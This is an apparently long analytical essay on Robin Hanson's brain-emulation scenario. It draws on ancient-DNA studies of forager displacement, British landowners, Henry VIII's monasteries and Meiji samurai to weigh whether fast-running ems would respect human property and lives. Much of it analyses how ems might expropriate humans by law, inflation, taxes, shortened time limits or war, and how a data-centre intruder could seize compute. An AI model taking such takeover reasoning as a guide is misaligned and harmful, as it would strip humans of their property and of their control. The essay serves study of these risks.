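Genomes also don't show whether the farmers killed the foragers, infected them or simply outnumbered them. For the route through the Balkans into central Europe, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, approached the question by simulating the spread of farming many times and keeping the runs that best matched the genomes of 67 ancient people. In those runs, the farmers' effective population was about five times the foragers'. (Effective population is the number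 of people in an idealised population with the same genetic diversity, which is usually well below a headcount.)

The simulation also had a setting for how strongly the two groups competed, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the best estimate was between 15 and 33 per cent. That fits the island example, in which one group outgrows the other without much direct conflict. However, Tsoupas and colleagues estimated competition only for the part of the route north of about 43 degrees latitude. South of that, they assumed full competition from the start.

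### Where forager ancestry came back

Britain is near one end of the range. In *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) sequenced 317 ancient genomes, analysed them with more than 1,300 others, and found a boundary running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, farmers almost completely replaced foragers in many areas, beginning in the Balkans around 6700 BC and reaching Denmark around 3900 BC. East of it, foragers' ancestry hardly changed until about 3000 BC, and farming arrived several thousand years later than in the west.

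Some forager ancestry returned in the west over the following centuries, so foragers must have survived near the farming villages and had children with the villagers. In Iberia, later farmers shared more DNA with western European foragers than the first farmers did, according to *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*. This suggests that farmers mixed with local people after arriving. Tsoupas and colleagues found that mixing along the continental route increased over time in each place for about 70 generations, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 136.

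Allentoft and colleagues estimate that the returning share of forager ancestry rarely exceeded 10 per cent, but the exceptions vary widely. Early farmers in Portugal had 27 to 43 per cent local forager ancestry, and the mixing had begun only about 200 years earlier. Neolithic Danes had up to about 25 per cent forager ancestry, but little of it came from Danish foragers. In Poland, *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports local forager ancestry ranging from 9 to 97 per cent among individuals. Foragers with no farmer ancestry still lived in north-central Poland in 4300 BC, according to *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland*, and the two groups kept mixing for three millennia.

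### The wetlands of the Rhine and Meuse

Foragers in western Europe held out longest where the land was bad for farming. Around 5500 BC, farmers settled the fertile soils in the south of the Netherlands and nearby parts of Belgium and Germany. The river deltas, peat bogs and dunes to the north were full of fish and game. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) studied 112 people who lived in the wider region between 8500 and 1700 BC. People in the wetlands and along the rivers still had 40 to 50 per cent forager ancestry some 3,000 years after it had dwindled in most of Europe.

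These people had contact with farmers. They grew some crops and kept some animals, but continued to rely on hunting, fishing and gathering. They also had children with farmers. All 43 men whose male line the team could trace had Y chromosomes typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lines probably came from farmers. Olalde and colleagues infer that women from farming communities joined forager communities and may have brought knowledge of farming with them. The foragers could therefore adopt the farming practices that suited them without being absorbed into farming communities.

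This arrangement ended after 2500 BC. A population associated with Bell Beaker pottery formed in the region, and only 13 to 18 per cent of its ancestry came from local people. The rest came from migrants whose ancestors included herders from the eastern steppe. The land had protected its inhabitants from one kind of farmer, but not from people with different skills who arrived much later. Humans living in places that ems don't want might likewise be safe only until the ems find a use for those places.

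Bell Beaker users from the same area then carried a little of the wetland foragers' ancestry to Britain, where the newcomers replaced 90 to 100 per cent of the ancestry of the farmers who had displaced Cheddar Man's people. Those British foragers had left almost no genetic trace. By joining an expanding population, the wetland foragers left more descendants than they would have by holding out alone.

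Britain's old monuments also survived the change. Olalde and colleagues note that people continued to build and use sites such as Stonehenge and Avebury, and that culturally significant changes came only in the 23rd century BC. An institution can outlast the people who founded it by passing to others. Ems might similarly keep human parliaments, courts and universities going for a very long time with little human influence in them.

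### Becoming farmers, serving farmers and suing them

Some foragers gained enormously from farming because they took it up first. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* finds that the gene pool of central Anatolia's foragers persisted for seven millennia, through the change to farming. Local people learned to farm, and farmers descended from Anatolian populations later replaced most of Europe's foragers and became the largest source of present-day Europeans' ancestry. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* finds that people in the Baltic region also took up farming gradually, with little or no genetic input from incoming farmers.

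Foragers as a whole did not share in the Anatolians' success. The foragers of Britain were about as closely related to the first farmers as any two distant human populations are, and they gained nothing from that kinship. An em economy could divide humans in the same way. The thousand or so people whose copies filled the labour market would resemble the Anatolian foragers, and everyone else would be more like the British ones.

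Other foragers became farmers' clients. In the forests of central Africa, Efe foragers have long supplied Lese villagers with meat, honey and labour in exchange for crops and iron. Many forest foragers speak languages that came from their farming neighbours. In the nineteenth-century Tswana kingdoms, many San, the foraging peoples of southern Africa, were hereditary servants who herded cattle for richer families. Clients have some influence over the farmers' economy because farmers want what they supply. Humans might keep a little influence of this kind by selling services that only humans can perform, but ems on subsistence wages would buy few such services.

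Some San have more recently sued a state in its own courts. In 1961 the colonial government of what is now Botswana created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, where San families lived and hunted. Botswana's government later moved most of them out, and in 2002 it stopped supplying water and food to those who remained. Former residents sued, with help from a foreign campaign group, Survival International. In December 2006 the High Court ruled by two judges to one that the government had wrongly dispossessed them. It also ruled that the government did not have to resume supplying water and food.

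The government then allowed only the people named in the lawsuit to return without permits, and refused to let them reopen a borehole. They sued again, and in January 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that they could use the borehole and drill others, at their own expense.

A few hundred poor people defeated a government in its own courts. This is real influence, and nothing in the ancient DNA suggests that the foragers of Neolithic Britain had anything like it. But the litigants needed judges willing to rule against the state, lawyers who knew its law, money from abroad, and years to argue the case. They won the right to live on their land, but had no comparable say in what happened to the rest of the country. Humans suing in an em city might achieve something similar, provided its courts still recognised their claims.

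### What humans would start with

Humans would own shares in the new economy, and the island example can show how much this could matter. If the farmers accepted the foragers as the island's landlords and gave them a tenth of every harvest as rent, then after 300 years, with ten farmers for every forager, each forager would receive about as much food as one farmer grows. The foragers would still be only 9 per cent of the population, but they could live entirely on rent.

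Real foragers had land, which farmers needed, but they had no title to it that farmers would enforce. Humans would start with deeds, share certificates and courts, and the first em companies would borrow human money under human law. In the formula, humans therefore start with a substantial *k*, whereas foragers started with a *k* near zero and had no obvious way to increase it.

Humans would also have created the ems' minds. In one sense foragers created farmers too, since the first Anatolian farmers were foragers' children, but farming changed their descendants' values. Hanson argues that farmers came to accept more war, inequality, conformity and hard work than foragers did, partly because farming rewarded people who accepted them. An em begins with an adult human's memories and attachments, so early ems should feel more loyalty to humans than farmers felt to foragers they had never met.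 The Anatolian case gives less reason to expect that loyalty to last, since a kilo-em would experience a two-year era as 2,000 years.

Ems would also have less reason than farmers did to settle near the people they might displace. Farmers wanted a lot of land, much of it where foragers lived, while Hanson's ems crowd into a few cities. The Rhine and Meuse wetlands suggest that this separation could help humans for a long time, although a long time in an em economy might be only a few calendar years.

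### What foragers had that humans would lack

Foragers had a long time to respond to farming, which took about 2,800 years to spread from the Balkans to Denmark. People in the Rhine and Meuse wetlands lived near farmers for about 1,300 years before farming was fully established there, around 4200 BC. They could watch their neighbours for fifty generations and adopt pottery, cattle or crops when it seemed worthwhile. Kilo-ems would experience about the same 1,300 years in the 16 months a human government might take to decide how to respond to them.

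Foragers could also become farmers, and no known difference in mental ability prevented this. A forager's child who grew up in a village could learn everything the villagers knew, whereas no education would enable a human child to keep up with a conversation between kilo-ems. No two human groups in history have differed in speed of thought by anything close to a thousandfold, so history provides no basis for estimating how much that difference would reduce the value of owning shares or having a vote.

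Finally, foragers and farmers could have children together. That is how forager ancestry returned in Iberia and Poland, and how people in the Rhine and Meuse wetlands left descendants across north-western Europe. A human and an em cannot have a child, and because ems reproduce by exact copying, their clans would not gradually absorb human families. A human could join the ems by being scanned. But a forager who married into a village only had to be an ordinary worker, while a newly scanned em would compete for jobs with copies of the thousand most productive people alive.

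### Landowners who owned the new economy

Britain's landed aristocracy is closer to Caplan's wealthy foragers. In the eighteenth century a few thousand families owned much of the country and largely governed it. Industry overtook farming as a share of national income around 1820, but landowners shared in the gains because they owned things that industry needed. English law generally gave a landowner the coal beneath his land, so mining companies paid him for every ton. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines towards Manchester. The Marquess of Bute opened a large dock at Cardiff in 1839, and the Grosvenor family leased building land in the most fashionable parts of London.

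The landed families also began with a strong hold on the state that made the rules for industry. Hereditary peers sat in the House of Lords by right, and landowners and their relations filled most of the House of Commons until the 1880s. Lord Salisbury, a marquess, led the government from the Lords until 1902. So they kept a great deal of political power for two or three generations after their original source of wealth was no longer the largest part of the economy.

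They lost it in stages. Parliament gave the vote to some middle-class men in 1832 and to many working men in 1867 and 1884. Cheap American grain cut the price of wheat by about half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. After two general elections and a threat to create hundreds of new peers, they accepted the Parliament Act of 1911, under which they could delay most laws but no longer block them. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers from the Lords.

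Many families also sold their estates, but some kept their fortunes long after losing their power. Parliament paid the owners of the country's unmined coal about £66 million when it nationalised the coal under an Act of 1938. The Grosvenors are still among the richest families in Britain. Humans might likewise remain very rich after they stop governing.

How long that would take depends on which measure of time matters. In the roughly ninety years from 1820 to 1911, the British economy grew about sixfold, or a little over two and a half doublings. An em economy would double that many times in about two and a half years if it doubled yearly, and in about eleven weeks if it doubled monthly. If experienced time matters, a kilo-em would live through ninety years in 33 days.

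Each measure fits part of what happened to the landowners. New industrial fortunes grew with the economy, so its doublings are a reasonable guide to how quickly rivals could match the old elite's wealth. Elections and new laws took as long as people needed to campaign, argue and vote, and ems could do all three at their own speed. But any step that needed a human court or a human majority would still take months or years. The landowners' ninety years are therefore not a forecast of ninety calendar years for humans.

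Humans would begin with a larger share of the new economy than the British landowners ever had. In the earlier illustration, humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and lose a tenth of their share with each doubling, so they would still own about 69 per cent after two and a half doublings. But the landowners were adapting to people much like themselves. A duke could understand a mill owner's business, sit beside him in Parliament, and marry his son to the mill owner's daughter.

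### How much a few cases can prove

The foragers of Britain show that a group can govern itself without interference and still lose nearly all its influence over the place where it lives. The landowners show that owning part of a new economy can preserve political power for generations but doesn't guarantee that it will last. A single case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but these cases don't give the probability of either outcome for humans.

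The farmers who reached Britain, Iberia, Denmark and the Rhine delta all descended largely from one population in Anatolia and around the Aegean, and they brought related crops, animals and customs. The ancient genomes from these places therefore provide less independent evidence about the displacement of foragers than the number of places suggests. They are better evidence about how geography and timing affected one expansion than about what happens whenever a new economy appears.

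DNA is also an indirect measure of influence. It shows who had children, so it cannot distinguish a forager who became a village leader from one whom the villagers enslaved. Forager ancestry of 10 per cent is compatible with foragers having had no power, or with a few having had a great deal. A people can also spread its ideas while leaving few descendants. For example, Olalde and colleagues studied three people from settlements in the coastal Netherlands that used a new style of pottery from the east shortly before the Bell Beaker period. One had none of the eastern migrants' steppe ancestry, and the other two had only a little.

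In his wider argument, Hanson counts three great transitions: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. In each, he says, people who adopted the new way of life soon dominated those who kept to the old one. Even if that is right, three cases are weak evidence about a fourth. If the old group kept its position in 63 per cent of such transitions, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing three in a row in which it didn't. The calculation also treats the three as random draws from the same kind of event, which they plainly aren't. Hanson himself calls past transitions a weak basis for predicting the next one.

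Hanson also points out that the gains from successive transitions have been shared more widely, a trend that would favour humans if it continued. When modern humans spread, the Neanderthals contributed only a few per cent of later people's DNA. A larger fraction of foragers joined the farmers, and the gains from industry eventually reached much of the world. Hanson attributes the trend to people's growing ability to copy whoever went first and to regions' growing need for what others produced. He expects ems to break it because the descendants of very few humans would dominate the new economy, even though most humans would become richer. Humans could buy shares in that economy, but they could not copy what made ems productive without becoming ems themselves.

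## Would emulations leave humans their property and their lives?

People who stayed human would live on what they owned, under laws that ems increasingly wrote and enforced. Hanson thinks ems might respect their property for the same reasons workers now respect retirees' property.

### Why nobody robs the retired

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the em economy's retirees, since they own everything from which it grows. Workers today could overpower retired people and take their houses and savings. Hanson argues that they don't because a seizure would threaten the legal, financial and political order on which workers also rely, and because workers have many direct social ties to the retired. He thinks ems might hold back too if they shared these systems with humans and kept many ties to them.

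The first reason could apply even among strangers. Suppose a clan has lent its savings to a power company, and half of the company's other lenders are human. If a court cancels the company's debts to humans, the clan has to wonder whether its own loan will be canceled next. It will charge more interest or stop lending, which will hurt any em who needs a loan for hardware.

But this protects humans only if ems cannot rob them without alarming one another, and governments have sometimes taken one group's property without alarming other owners. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 monasteries and other religious houses in England and Wales and took their land. Other landowners mostly did not panic about their own estates. Many bought monastic land from the Crown, and when Henry's daughter Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let them keep it. Everyone knew who was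 a monk, so everyone else could feel fairly safe, and ems could tell who was human just as easily.

Hanson himself points out another weakness in the comparison. People today expect to retire, "while ems don't expect to become human". A worker who votes to protect pensions is protecting her own future income. He answers that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways to humans. A working em who wanted a safe retirement would therefore want courts that protected slow people living on savings. But her parliament could limit that protection to ems. Humans would be safer if they and retired ems held shares in the same funds, and the funds kept no record of which owners were human.

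Real retirees are also less secure than the comparison suggests. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after its debt crisis began in 2010, although Greek workers expected to grow old and many had parents living on those pensions.

### Short people and tall people

Hanson made a broader version of the argument in 1994, when he asked what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital. He compared this to short people killing all the tall people tonight. He argued that many groups could take over by force if their members could coordinate, but short people have reasons not to try, since they know that blond people might be the next victims and some of their best friends are tall. Groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, fight more often.

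For this reason, he advised people to integrate uploads into human society and not to segregate, heavily tax or own them. He wanted both groups to lend and sell through the same institutions. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

Hanson's later scenario makes this advice hard to follow. Humans live far from the em cities, and a five-minute phone call with a human would take a typical kilo-em three and a half subjective days. If she called her human sister once a month, a subjective lifetime would pass between calls. She could make a slow copy of herself to stay in touch, but then the copy would have the relationship instead of her. Humans and ems could well go on sharing banks and courts after their social ties had ended.

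Living together does not guarantee peace either. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi lived in the same villages, spoke the same language and often intermarried. In the genocide that began in April 1994, a month after Hanson's essay, soldiers, militias and neighbours killed at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. Men at roadblocks picked out victims by their identity cards, which recorded ethnic group. Integration probably makes such violence less likely, but it protects people much less once attackers can easily tell the groups apart, and a kilo-em could identify humans without checking cards.

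### Half a per cent per generation

Caplan's main objection on Econlib was that ems would have many opportunities to change their minds. He supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity. Since ems experience millennia in one human year, he put the chance of expropriation in a human year at around 40 per cent.

If the risk in each generation is *q*, and each generation decides independently, the chance that humans have lost their property after *n* generations is

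*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 0.005, *P* reaches 40 per cent after about 102 generations. Ems would have to run about 2,550 times as fast as humans to fit that many 25-year generations into a calendar year. Kilo-ems would have 40 generations a year, so the risk would be about 18 per cent in one year and 33 per cent in two. If a generation lasts as long as an em's career, perhaps a subjective century, kilo-ems would have only ten generations a year, and the yearly risk would be about 5 per cent.

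These corrections help humans only if the em era is short. If the economy doubles every year instead of every month, the era could last ten calendar years or more. At 40 generations a year, the risk that ems turn against humans would reach about 87 per cent after ten years, although humans would also have longer to prepare.

In a later reply to Hanson on Econlib, Caplan wrote that his argument implied humans were likely to be wiped out one year into the em era, and asked Hanson to explain any error in it. This overstates his result, which was a 40 per cent chance that humans would lose their property. That chance is less than even, and humans might survive the loss.

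He also gave no evidence for the figure of 0.5 per cent. Over 40 generations, humans would face a 2 per cent chance of expropriation if the risk per generation were 0.05 per cent, and an 87 per cent chance if it were 5 per cent.

### Does every generation carry the same risk?

The formula assumes that the odds are the same in every generation, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. Caplan expected the odds to get worse. He argued on Econlib that within a few generations ems would develop a "radically separate identity and social network", which could lead to genocidal conflict. The odds could also improve, because each generation that honoured human claims would add more precedents and more contracts that depended on those claims.

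Caplan's 0.5 per cent could instead be an average of two very different cases. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that em politics is stable and humans face no risk, and a 5 per cent chance that it is hostile and the risk is 10 per cent per generation. The risk in the first generation is then 0.5 per cent. But the total risk over all generations can never exceed 5 per cent, because humans are only at risk in the hostile case. If they survive the first few dozen generations, they are almost certainly in the stable case.

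The table compares these possibilities for kilo-ems with 25-year generations.

| Risk per generation | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5% | 18% | 33% |
| Starts at 0.5%, then grows by a fiftieth each generation | 26% | 62% |
| Starts at 0.5%, then shrinks by a tenth each generation | 5% | 5% |
| 5% chance of a hostile world, with a 10% risk per generation | 5% | 5% |

Copying makes it doubtful that ems would have separate generations. If a clan restarts its workers every morning from the same archived mind, they will have much the same opinions at the end of the year as at the beginning. Such a clan could stay loyal to humans, or go on disliking them, for a very long subjective time.

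Ems would also have less to gain from taking humans' wealth as the economy grew. In the earlier illustration, humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth, so ems could become ten times as rich by taking it. After 12 doublings of the economy, taking humans' wealth would make ems only about a third richer, and after 24 only about 8 per cent richer. Ems would therefore gain most at the start, when humans still control the armies and courts. Humans would be less able to stop them later.

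In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied that Caplan had misread him as offering "more reassurance than I can", and that a reasonable hope is quite different from telling people not to worry. He added that even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what might happen to them afterwards.

This answers the charge that he promised too much, but it leaves humans with very little. Someone who is 30 when the era begins might need her property for another fifty years. *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* makes the related point that the era may not last long in calendar time before it turns into something far more radical. If the economy doubles only once a year, Hanson's hope also has to hold for a much longer em era than he had in mind.

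### Losing property without a fight

Humans could lose most of their property without anybody breaking a law. *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says humans should do quite well if they own some capital, avoid a population explosion, and do not have too much of their property stolen or "artfully manouvered away". It calls these dangers fairly small and says humans are unlikely to become the "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings" that Bostrom describes.

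The difference in speed is a reason to take artful manoeuvring more seriously. A kilo-em experiences the time from Friday evening to Monday morning as nearly seven years. Her government could debate a devaluation, pass it and carry it out before human bondholders got back to work. Inflation reduces the value of bonds and bank deposits, which promise a fixed sum of money, but shares and land usually hold their value better.

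Japan's samurai, a class of hereditary warriors, were rentiers who lived on stipends from their lords until a new national government took over the payments in the nineteenth century. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds. Inflation then reduced the bonds' real value, and by 1880 the price of rice had roughly doubled. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and an army made up largely of conscripts defeated them. Most of the leading officials behind the policy were samurai themselves. Ems who remember being human might be equally willing to stop paying humans.

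A tax could do the same thing while looking mild to the ems who voted for it. Suppose they tax all wealth at 0.1 per cent a year, but count years as kilo-ems experience them. A human would pay the tax a thousand times in a calendar year and end up with about 37 per cent of what she would otherwise have had. Rich ems would pay too, but if the government gave the money to working ems, most voters would gain.

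Those voters might well believe they were doing the right thing. Shulman and Bostrom write about digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", which such minds might have because they could benefit far more than humans from the same resources. An em copied from an ordinary person has no such claim. But ems on subsistence wages could make a familiar case for redistribution by pointing to human millionaires who do no work.

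Property law also contains time limits, and ems would have sensible reasons to change them. Hanson lists patents among the assets that humans could own. A patent usually lasts 20 years, which a kilo-em would experience as 20,000. If an em legislature restored the term to 20 years of its own citizens' time, a human's patent would expire in about a week. Many American states take custody of bank accounts left untouched for three to five years. If those years were measured in kilo-em time, they would pass in 26 to 44 hours, and an account that a human ignored over a weekend could legally count as abandoned. While humans still controlled legislatures, they could write calendar time into such laws, but a later legislature could remove it.

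Humans might survive all of this on charity. Henry VIII, for example, paid pensions to most of the monks whose houses he closed. Supporting 8 billion humans at $12,000 each would cost $96 trillion a year. That is most of present world output, but it would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of output after ten doublings. Ems who felt only slightly sorry for humans could then afford to keep them all alive, though the next generation of ems could end the support.

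### War and stolen computers

In 1994, Hanson saw no clear military consequences of uploading apart from the dangers of any sudden change. Soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear death, and a commander whose soldiers were killed would lose only hardware. He regarded this as one more case of labour getting cheaper. Cheaper labour does not determine whether attack is easier than defence, or how fast a country can arm relative to its economic growth.

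*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises some reasons from Bostrom's book to hope that humans and ems could avoid fighting: humans should be able to predict minds that resemble their own, ems should understand humans equally well, and ems should have motives and values similar to ours. But humans may not be able to reason about minds that run much faster than theirs. Similar motives also don't guarantee peace. People have fought many wars against others whose motives they understood well, and Caplan fears human-like ems far more than docile ones.

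A growing em economy could make war attractive even to people who wanted peace. Humans would be strongest at the start and would weaken relative to ems each time the economy doubled. If they expected ems to take their property later, they would have a reason to attack early. Ems who expected an attack would have a reason to disarm humans first. A treaty might help, but the kilo-ems who signed it would finish their careers in about five weeks, and humans would then have to trust successors they had never met.

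Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, connect the danger to computer security. An em needs processor time as a human needs food. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between human states if processor time were easy to steal.

Suppose a data centre can run a million ems at human speed. An intruder who seized it could have a million loyal workers within minutes, or a thousand running at a thousand times human speed. Each of the faster workers would have nearly three subjective years a day to plan the next break-in. A government that feared losing its own data centres this way might bomb a suspected intruder's hardware without waiting for proof.

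Humans could also lose their savings to such thieves. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that groups which spend less of their income on competing would have to defend their resources against "military, algorithmic (information security), memetic or political" attacks. The commenter doubted that anybody knows how to build a society in which such groups could keep their share indefinitely. An intruder good enough to take over a data centre could probably also alter the record of who owns it.

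Eckersley and Sandberg agree with Hanson that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start. They also tentatively favour publishing the methods and software, because openness would make emulation safer if its computers could be kept secure, though it might make things worse if deep insecurity proved unavoidable. The most useful precaution for human owners might be to keep a paper copy of the share register. An honest court could use it to undo a theft, but it would not help if a legislature changed what the shares were worth.
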